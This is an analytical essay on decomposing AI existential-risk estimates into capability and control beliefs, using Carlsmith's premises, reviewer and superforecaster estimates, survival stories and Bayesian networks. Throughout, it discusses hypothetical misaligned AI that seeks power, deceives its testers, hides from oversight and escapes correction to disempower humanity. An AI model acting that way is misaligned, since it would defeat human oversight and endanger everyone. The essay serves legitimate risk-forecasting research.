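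### When control depends on the arrival date

So far, the calculations have assumed that each person's conditional risk stays the same when their capability belief changes. This is often wrong, because if capable AI comes early, researchers have less time to work on alignment and governments less time to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument to Axios in *First look* (2026), saying that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

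The fix is to divide the future into periods and add up the risk from each one:

P(catastrophe) = sum over periods of P(capable AI first arrives in that period) × P(catastrophe given arrival in that period)

Ann's and Ben's totals could have come from these beliefs:

| | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Conditional risk if it arrives by 2035 | Chance of arrival from 2036 to 2100 | Conditional risk if it arrives then | Total risk |
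|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% + 6% = 36% |
| Ben | 5% | 10% | 25% | 4% | 0.5% + 1% = 1.5% |

Ann still has a 90% chance of capable AI by 2100 and an average conditional risk of 40%. Ben still has 30% and 5%. With Ben's arrival dates and her own conditional risks, Ann's total falls to 7.5%. The simple method gave 12% because it kept her average at 40%, which partly reflects her expectation that AI will come early. With Ann's arrival dates and his own conditional risks, Ben's total rises to 7.2%, compared with 4.5% under the simple method.

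When we average the two orders again, capability explains about 50% of the gap, up from 39%. Some of the apparent disagreement about control was about timing. Ann's average conditional risk would be only 25% if she had Ben's dates.

Mei and Lin give a general warning that swapping works only if every hybrid makes sense, so inputs that depend on each other should move together. Neither Ann nor Ben would recognize a view that combines Ben's dates with Ann's 40%.

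### How much a year of delay is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) offers a simple model of how the conditional risk changes over time. The model starts with a 50% chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built it in 2022. Each further year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, so alignment takes about 50 years to solve.

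Two people could fully accept this model and still appear to disagree about control. If one expects superintelligence in 2032 and the other in 2062, they will report conditional risks of 40% and 10%, even though they agree about how hard alignment is and how fast the research is going. Asking each of them for the risk at both dates would reveal this agreement.

McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the straight line is a guess. Early progress could be faster if researchers solve the easy problems first, but later work could be more useful because researchers will know more about what kind of system they need to align. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. If AI ends up doing most of the alignment research, a few months near the end could contribute more than the decade before, and the length of that final period would be what matters. Thomas Larsen, who wrote a plan with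 Kokotajlo and others to slow AI development, told Axios that he wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Conditional risk also depends on the date for a purely mechanical reason. When a question asks about catastrophe by 2100, an AI that arrives in 2090 has only ten years to cause one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates this effect by treating loss of control as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

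Suppose two people agree that capable AI would carry a constant loss-of-control hazard of 0.005 a year, and that any loss of control would be catastrophic. If one expects capable AI in 2040 and the other in 2090, their conditional risks by 2100 are 26% and 5%, even though they agree about control. Asking about the risk over a fixed period after capable AI arrives, such as 30 years, removes the difference.

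This matters less for someone who thinks most of the danger comes around the time the AI arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the ongoing danger of having a model in the world ("state hazard") from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows ("step hazard"). McAleese treats superintelligence as a step hazard, so the years left before 2100 hardly matter in that model. By contrast, one of the skeptics in the 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, expected an advanced AI to take some time to become misaligned and a long time after that to try to kill everyone. James said their view of the risk would be substantially different for later centuries.

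### Why a later arrival could be worse

Some people expect conditional risk to rise with delay. McAleese's best argument for this is hardware overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper while nobody builds superintelligence, many more groups will be able to afford to build it once it becomes possible. Small labs may have no safety team, and a race with more competitors is harder to coordinate. A war between major powers in the meantime would make cooperation harder still.

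The world may also change in both helpful and harmful ways. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, governments and companies will probably be better at adopting AI if the most advanced systems come later, but by then AI propaganda may have degraded public debate and biological risks may be higher. In the paper's scenario for 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, which could mean a closer race.

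Other arguments against delay have nothing to do with the control belief. McAleese notes that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pandemics. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the existential risk from such technologies at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. That is a reason to want superintelligence sooner, but it doesn't make a late AI any harder to control. (Asteroids, nuclear war and similar background risks add only about 0.003% a year, which is some 300 times smaller than the point a year that McAleese expects from alignment research.)

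The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. His models include progress in safety research during a delay. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), if the initial risk is low, the best strategy is to launch as soon as possible unless safety progress is exceptionally fast, in which case the delay should be only a couple of months. Someone can therefore believe that waiting makes AI safer and still oppose waiting, so their position on a pause is weak evidence of what they think about control.

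If two people disagree about whether delay helps, the average of the two swapping orders can be seriously misleading. Take another invented pair, Cleo and Dev, who are both certain that capable AI will arrive by 2100:

| | Chance it arrives early | Conditional risk if early | Chance it arrives late | Conditional risk if late | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 80% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
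| Dev | 20% | 5% | 80% | 10% | 9% |

Giving Dev Cleo's dates lowers his total by 3 points, because he thinks early AI is safer. Giving Cleo Dev's dates lowers hers by 12, because she thinks late AI is safer. The Shapley value for timing is 4.5 points, or 17% of the gap. This figure hides the fact that if they both learned AI was coming early, Cleo would become more worried and Dev less.

The reason for a delay can matter as much as its length. Someone who expects capable AI by 2030 and has to suppose that it arrives in 2060 might imagine slow technical progress, or a ban that followed a serious accident and later broke down. Those two worlds could have very different conditional risks despite the same arrival date. When the answer depends on several such causes, a sum over dates is too simple, and a Bayesian network is a better way to track them.

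## Splitting the risk into a chain of premises

A single belief about control doesn't show whether someone is relying on alignment, oversight or society's response. You can find out by listing the steps to catastrophe and asking them for the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the answers gives their estimate of the total risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

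*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known list, which has six premises about the APS systems described earlier. These systems have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve. Each premise is a claim about what will be true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Capability |
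| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Mostly capability |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Control (alignment) |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Control (alignment and oversight) |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Control (society's response) |
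| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Harm |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Dividing by the first premise's probability gives a 7.9% chance of catastrophe given that APS systems are feasible.

The second premise is hard to classify. Carlsmith doubts it mainly because most tasks may not require planning or strategic awareness, and collections of specialized systems may do them instead. The dangerous kind of AI would then be feasible but rare, so this is mostly a doubt about capability.

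Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he doesn't require perfect alignment. A system only has to behave well in the situations it will encounter, and developers can limit its capabilities, monitor it and train hard against visible power-seeking. Ordinary testing should also expose many problems, unless the system deceives its testers.

On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to give some warning, but also expects the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the others. The fifth premise is far from certain because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity. Still, Carlsmith thinks a world that has suffered that much damage is in serious trouble.

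Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to produce that total, such as raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

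### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. The reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI researcher Neel Nanda, as well as Kokotajlo and Soares. Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, later put the same questions to its own panel. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The last column below gives the product of each row.

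| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
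| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

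Soares shortened the chain by replacing every premise after the first with two broader ones. With 85% for the first premise and 95% for each of the other two, the overall probability is 77%. A second anonymous reviewer, a computer scientist, gave no number for the third premise and put the overall probability below 0.001%.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer reach similar total risk estimates for opposite reasons. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but about a 17% chance of catastrophe if they are. The engineer's figures are 90% and 2.5%.

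For any two reviewers, the log method from the previous section gives the first premise's share of the gap between them. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differ by a factor of 84 on the total and a factor of 3.1 on the first premise, so its share is ln 3.1 / ln 84, or about 25%. The share for a whole group is the average of the shares for every pair, weighted by the square of each pair's log gap. This equals the covariance of the log first premise and the log total, divided by the variance of the log total.

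| Group | Share from premise 1 | Share from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, without Thorstad | 25% | 75% |
| Eleven reviewers, with Thorstad | 2% | 98% |
| Nineteen individual superforecasters | under 1% | over 99% |
| The same superforecasters without the three lowest products | 6% | 94% |

(The reviewer rows include Soares and count Wallace's missing answer as 100%. The superforecaster rows use the answers that 21 people gave in September 2022, before they discussed the questions, and leave out one whose product was zero and one who skipped a premise.)

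Thorstad's numbers affect the result so much because the log scale gives a lot of weight to tiny numbers. But capability explains less than half of the spread in every version. Counting the second premise as part of capability raises capability's share by only about one percentage point among the nine reviewers other than Thorstad who gave that premise a separate number.

Part of this comes from the structure of the chain. The first premise is a single probability, which nobody here put below 5%, while the rest is a product of five probabilities and can become extremely small. The numbers are also rough, since Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for "a loose sense" of what each reviewer thought.

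Almost all of the superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether an AI disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's estimates that APS systems would be feasible, that people would want to build them and that alignment would be hard. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by misaligned APS systems by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. But they gave such a disaster only a 5% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

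On the log scale, this fifth premise accounts for 65% of the gap in the product, the fourth for 30% and the sixth for 27%. The first three together account for −22%, because the superforecasters' answers to those would have produced a higher total than Carlsmith's. So a debate between them about whether alignment is hard would not address their main disagreement, because the superforecasters already think it is hard but expect society to recover when alignment fails.

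The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a question about values. The superforecasters' median was 40%, so many of them doubted it. Aschenbrenner gave 50%, arguing that the values of AIs that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than ours. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because he sees it as substantially a matter of ethics. He also found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and moved only somewhat in their direction.

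### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side. They ask how humanity might survive, and discuss four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
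- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The first two stories bear on the capability belief and the last two on the control belief. The ban fits slightly awkwardly, because someone who expects one has a low capability belief even if they think the technology would be easy to build. So it helps to ask which kind of plateau someone expects.

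Each story has its own difficulty. AI that helps improve AI could break through a technical plateau, and even human-level systems might be dangerous enough if millions of them ran the economy and controlled weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among countries that each want the benefits of AI. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and conflict over humans' plans to control AI. Oversight relies on fallible people and switches, and small risks add up over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

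That long horizon makes their totals hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. Their definition of destruction is also different. It includes a permanent loss of human autonomy but leaves out cases where AI holds political control and people still run their own lives.

Doom requires all four stories to fail, so the calculation multiplies the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier stories have already failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grouping the stories in pairs splits the five imaginary forecasters in the paper into capability and control:

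| Forecaster | Chance of each story, in the order above | Extremely powerful AI exists | Destruction given such AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

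The two "fans" have nearly the same beliefs about capability, even though they seem to disagree about a ban. The cultural plateau fan's total is more than twice as high because this person has so little faith in alignment and oversight if there is no plateau.

The pessimist's estimate of doom, 65.61%, is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, 0.01%. The paper wrongly says that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. Their estimates of survival, 99.99% and 34.39%, differ by a factor of less than 3.

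Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a very low estimate of the risk is hard to justify. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% still has at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the total risk under 5% then requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. That is correct, but many people are that confident in control, and the arithmetic alone can't show that they are wrong.

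According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), this approach reverses the usual starting point by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity could survive. That puts the burden of proof on the optimists, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. In both, catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong, so each added step can only lower its probability. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance of coming true would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3%.

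### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation tends to produce numbers that are too low. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to get through. A 50% chance at each stage gives 1.6% overall.

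Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any mistake has to be in the probabilities themselves. The main mistake, according to the passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is failing to make each one conditional on passing the earlier stages. A Trump who had already survived four stages would have been a much stronger candidate than he was in August, when Silver made his estimate. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's method still gave that stronger candidate only a 25% chance of passing the last two.

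People also avoid extreme probabilities. If someone should give each of six stages 95% but feels uncomfortable going above 80%, their combined probability falls from 74% to 26%. And the outcome may not need every stage. For example, an AI that never looked attractive to deploy could still cause a catastrophe if someone released it by accident.

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that the risk is at least 5%, but argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5% is much too low. Soares sees catastrophe as disjunctive, meaning that many different failures could each cause it, while survival needs many things to go right together. Soares also expects developers and governments to handle alignment incompetently and waste any warnings they get, so humanity could fail even if alignment isn't especially hard. Lifland similarly objects that Carlsmith uses the chain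 to ask how the world might avoid a catastrophe, and would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

Carlsmith accepts that all three biases are possible and that the product is a lower bound, because some catastrophes would skip a premise. Including them might raise the total by a percentage point or two. But Carlsmith notes that a short chain can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

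As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Versions that listed the ways things could turn out fine gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak, as Carlsmith partly admits, because the same person chose all the numbers after getting used to the original six. The positive versions also only replace each probability with its complement (65% becomes 35%), so catastrophe still requires all of those ways to fail. They don't test Soares's claim that survival is the outcome with many requirements.

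*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing separate routes to an outcome can make the outcome seem more likely than it is. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 18%. If someone overestimates each route at 7%, which still sounds small, the combined estimate rises to about 52%.

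There is some evidence that splitting the risk into premises changes people's estimates. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo gave 65% overall. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.007%, about 1/700 of the 5% that person gave overall. The panel's final medians multiply to 0.2%, while its median overall estimate was 1%. Multiplying medians could explain some of the panel's gap, and overall estimates may include scenarios that don't require every premise.

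The panel also answered a two-step version. It gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe through loss of control by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is twelve times the six-step product. The later deadline and the different kind of AI explain part of this large difference.

### How one person can reach two totals

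Take an invented forecaster, Eve, who thinks capable AI has an 80% chance of existing by 2100. Half of a survey's respondents get a form listing what has to go wrong, and the other half get one listing what has to go right. Eve could plausibly fill them in like this:

| Steps to catastrophe, given capable AI | Eve's answer | Steps to survival, given capable AI | Eve's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is misaligned | 50% | Researchers find a way to align it in time | 60% |
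| Oversight fails to stop it | 50% | All the leading developers use it | 60% |
| Society fails to contain the damage | 50% | Nobody else deploys an unsafe system | 60% |
| | | All this holds until 2100 | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 12.5% | Chance of survival | 13% |

The first form gives a total risk of 0.8 × 12.5%, or 10%, and the second gives 0.8 × 87%, or about 70%. None of Eve's answers look extreme, and on the second form she even thinks each step is more likely than not to go well.

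If two people who thought exactly like Eve filled in different forms, the methods in the previous section would attribute the entire gap between them to control, because both forms ask about capability in a single question and both people would give it the same answer. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with Carlsmith's chain. If a forecaster lowers every probability by 10% of its value, the first premise falls by 10% but the product of the other five falls by 41%, so a habit of giving cautious answers can look like confidence in control.

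Both forms introduce assumptions. Eve answered the first as if the defenses were independent. The second treats every step as essential, although humanity might survive an unsafe system if oversight caught it.

### How to catch the error

It's better to ask people for an overall estimate before showing them the chain of premises. Most of the reviewers and superforecasters gave overall estimates that almost exactly match the product of their answers for each premise, which suggests that they multiplied instead of judging the total separately. An estimate produced that way can't serve as a check on the product. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the product differed from their direct estimate, but only after they had worked through the premises.

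The next step is to collect both chains. Before each answer, the person writes a sentence describing the world in which all the earlier steps have happened. This is tedious, but it helps keep them from slipping back into thinking about today's world, as Silver probably did.

The person then reconciles the totals. Suppose Eve's direct estimate was 25%. Rereading the first form, she realizes that a misaligned AI would probably be good at hiding, so she raises the chance of oversight failure to 75%. She also thinks an AI that got that far would be hard to contain, so she raises the last step to 80%. The total is now 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 24%.

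On the second form, she forgot that survival doesn't depend on every developer behaving well. She rewrites each step to count backup defenses, such as oversight catching an unsafe system, and her answers become 90%, 90%, 90% and 95%. That gives a 69% chance of survival given capable AI and a total risk of 25%.

Eve shouldn't automatically trust her direct estimate over the chains. She could have started at 25% only because it sounded reasonable, and then adjusted the chains until they matched. She should give a reason for each change that would still make sense if she had never seen the other totals. If the totals remain far apart, she should report the range. Before any corrections, Eve would report a capability belief of 80% and a control belief between 13% and 87.5%, which is too wide to tell whether she disagrees with anyone about control.

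## Mapping the dispute as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements (nodes) joined by arrows. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes that point to it. Unlike a chain of premises, a network can include a cause that affects several steps at once. For example, fast progress in AI makes capable AI more likely to arrive and also leaves people less time to learn how to control it.

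### A network with three nodes

Suppose fast progress affects both capable AI and loss of control, and that people can lose control only if capable AI exists. With invented numbers, the tables look like this:

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | None | 50% |
| Capable AI | Fast progress | 90% if progress is fast, 30% if not |
| Loss of control | Fast progress, capable AI | With capable AI, 30% if progress is fast and 5% if not. Without capable AI, 0% |

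The total is the sum of the two ways to lose control:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.135 + 0.0075 = 14.25%

Capable AI arrives mostly when progress is fast, which is also when losing control is more likely. Of the 60% chance that capable AI arrives, 45 percentage points come from fast progress and 15 from slow progress. So if capable AI arrives, there is a 75% chance that progress was fast, and the chance of losing control is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 5%, or 23.75%. Multiplying this by 60% gives 14.25% again. Using the plain average of the two control figures, 17.5%, would give only 10.5%, because it gives fast progress a weight of 50% instead of 75%.

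The 3.75-point error comes entirely from the common cause. It equals 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.3 − 0.05), so it would disappear if fast progress had no effect on capability or no effect on control.

Multiplying a capability belief by a conditional risk still works if the person gives 23.75% as the conditional risk. But someone who pictures an average world and adds capable AI to it will answer 17.5%, because they forget that the arrival of capable AI is evidence of fast progress.

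A common cause can also make one disagreement look like two. Suppose Fay thinks fast progress is 80% likely and Gus thinks it is 20% likely, and they agree on every other number in the tables:

| | Fast progress | Capable AI | Loss of control given capable AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 80% | 78% | 28% | 21.9% |
| Gus | 20% | 42% | 16% | 6.6% |

The log method from earlier attributes 52% of this gap to capability and 48% to control. Yet Fay and Gus agree about how likely people are to lose control at either speed of progress. If they both learned that progress would be fast, they would both put the total at 27%. A debate about alignment would not bring their estimates closer, which is easy to see in the network because only one of their tables differs.

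### The 2019 map of key hypotheses

AI safety researchers diagrammed their disputes before they tried to put numbers on them. *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps 15 hypotheses. One is that current machine learning techniques will scale to human-level AI. Another is that the first such AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals rather than a collection of specialized services. Arrows show where accepting or rejecting one hypothesis favors another hypothesis, a scenario or a research approach. They represent "soft relations", not strict logical implications, and have no probabilities.

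Several of the hypotheses matter for beliefs about both capability and control. Whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly is a question about capability, but a sudden jump would also leave less opportunity to correct mistakes. Some researchers hope to build corrigible AI, which helps its overseers and so tends to correct errors in its own alignment. Cottier and Shah point out that developing it by trial and error assumes there will be no such jump. Whether machine learning scales is also a question about capability, but it matters for control too, because much of today's safety research could be irrelevant if human-level AI needs a different approach.

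The 2019 diagram is mostly technical. A commenter noted that it had no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default, and one of its two authors agreed that this seemed like a real crux. This is a large gap because the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether an AI disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Two people could agree on every box and still disagree strongly about control.

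### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to expand this diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. It published most of its map in 2021 as a series of posts, each covering one or more modules. A module is a smaller diagram with its own nodes and arrows. The project's term for capable AI is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The main modules divide between the two beliefs roughly as follows:

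| Modules | What they ask | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, AI progress, neuroscience, the race to HLMI, analogies with evolution and other domains | When and by what route will HLMI arrive? | Capability |
| Takeoff and discontinuities | Will AI's abilities jump, or will AI rapidly improve itself? | Both |
| Learned optimization | Will training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? | Control |
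| Safety agendas | Can researchers align HLMI in advance, or correct it as they go? | Control |
| Failure modes | Does one AI or a coalition take over, or do people lose control gradually? | Outcome |

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes the failure modes as the model's main outputs. Capability nodes and alignment nodes connect there and in the takeoff module. For example, whether HLMI will act as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed affects how quickly its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. So someone who doubts that AI will be an agent has a reason to expect both slower growth in capability and less trouble with control. A list of separate questions about each belief would miss this connection.

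The team built the map in Analytica, a visual modeling program. An arrow between two nodes means that knowing about one changes the probability of the other, not necessarily that one causes the other. The team planned to calculate the outputs by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random scenarios from the tables and counts how often each outcome occurs. Users would be able to replace the experts' numbers with their own.

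Before asking the experts for probabilities, the team wanted to find out what each one meant by the key terms. An interviewer would give an expert a set of cards with AI safety terms on them, ask them to sort the cards into groups, and discuss their reasons. Comparing the results would show where the experts' concepts differed. Later rounds would collect the probabilities and each expert's confidence in them. The model would also include doubts about the exercise itself, such as how reliable long-range forecasting is.

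Most of this plan seems to have gone unfinished. When the team published it, they had tried the card sorting only among themselves. In a comment on another post in the series, Englander said the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation, though they had built a dashboard for entering numbers. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes initial software that "can incorporate" probability estimates. There is no sign that outside experts ever filled in the tables for the full map.

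A 2023 follow-up, *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, did include expert estimates, but Carlsmith's reviewers had already given them for his six premises. Users can choose how much weight to give each reviewer and weigh the whole chain against broader considerations. MTAIR is therefore more useful as a list of nodes to consider than as evidence about what experts believe.

### Building a network with someone who disagrees

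A shared model can help people with opposed interests. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the California coast. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organizations involved agreed on a plan, and the state legislature made it law. AI risk is harder to model because the platforms already existed and people could study them. But the aim here is more modest, since two people only have to find out where they disagree.

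The two people should first agree on the network's structure. Each should draw their own nodes and arrows before seeing the other's, so that neither copies. They should draw an arrow from one node to another if learning about the first would change their probability for the second, even if they already knew the values of the second node's other parents. A Bayesian network can't contain loops, but an AI accident might lead to regulation, which might slow progress and so prevent further accidents. They can include this feedback by putting dates on the nodes, so that an accident by 2030 affects regulation by 2032, which affects capable AI by 2035.

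The next step is to word every node according to the earlier checklist. "Fast progress" is too vague, but "by 2030, AI matches top human researchers at AI research" is a good start.

Filling in the tables takes the most work. A yes-or-no node needs one probability for each combination of its parents, so every extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number:

| Parents | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
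| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

A node with ten parents would take 17 hours to fill in at one question a minute. Grouping the parents reduces the number of probabilities needed. Nine parents pointing straight at one node require 512, but only 32 are needed if the parents are grouped in threes, with each group feeding an intermediate node and those three nodes feeding the final one. This grouping assumes that each parent matters only through its group. Some nodes need no table because they follow a logical rule. For example, if a takeover requires both a misaligned AI and a failure of oversight, an AND node is enough.

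*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of a plan is probably good at the others too. But modeling every dependence takes a lot of work, since 5 inputs have 10 pairs that could be related and 10 inputs have 45. Workshop participants also doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are poor, because it can make a guess look precise. A dozen nodes is probably enough for two people trying to locate a disagreement.

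The finished tables need a coherence check. One good test is to ask the person who supplied them a question that runs against the direction of the arrows. In the three-node example, the tables imply a 75% chance that progress was fast, given that capable AI arrives. If the person says 50%, they should change a table or rethink their answer. They should also compare the total with a direct estimate made beforehand, as with a chain of premises.

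With more than two people, it may be necessary to combine their answers, and averaging the totals is safer than averaging the tables. Suppose one expert gives capable AI a 90% chance and a 50% conditional risk, and another gives 10% for both. Their totals are 45% and 1%, which average 23%. Averaging their tables first gives 50% and 30%, for a total of 15%, because it loses the information that the expert who expects capable AI also fears it more. Either average hides the disagreement, so the separate networks are worth keeping.

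Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers matter most. In the three-node example, raising one number by 10 percentage points and leaving the others alone has these effects:

| Number raised by 10 points | Increase in the 14.25% total |
|---|---|
| Loss of control given capable AI and fast progress | 4.5 points |
| Fast progress | 2.55 points |
| Capable AI given fast progress | 1.5 points |
| Loss of control given capable AI and slow progress | 1.5 points |
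| Capable AI given slow progress | 0.25 points |

Someone who disagrees with these tables should look first at the chance of losing control when progress is fast. Even a large disagreement about the chance of capable AI when progress is slow would barely matter. Two people can explain the gap between their estimates by swapping whole tables between their networks one at a time and averaging the effect of each swap over the possible orders, as with the two beliefs earlier.

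### When people reject each other's structure

Sometimes a disagreement about which arrows to draw is really about probabilities. If only one person thinks fast progress affects control, the network should keep the arrow from progress to control, and the other person can enter the same probability for fast and slow progress. This is equivalent to leaving the arrow out, so the shared network should include every arrow that either person wants, unless this creates a loop.

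Disagreements about the nodes are harder to resolve. At a workshop on the 2023 model, participants thought some takeovers, such as a silent coup by manipulation and economic pressure, would not naturally involve $1 trillion in damage along the way. They also noted that even if alignment is hard, some AI systems may be aligned and could help with defense. Several suggested splitting the alignment premise into two nodes, one for how hard it is to build aligned systems and one for whether anyone builds misaligned ones. Splitting a node often makes it acceptable to both sides.

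If it isn't, each person should build their own network. The two networks need to share only the nodes for capable AI, loss of control and catastrophe, with identical wording. Then each person fills in both networks, answering the other's questions as well as they can. Suppose Hana and Ivo get these totals (the numbers are invented):

| | Hana's structure | Ivo's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Hana's numbers | 22% | 15% |
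| Ivo's numbers | 8% | 2% |

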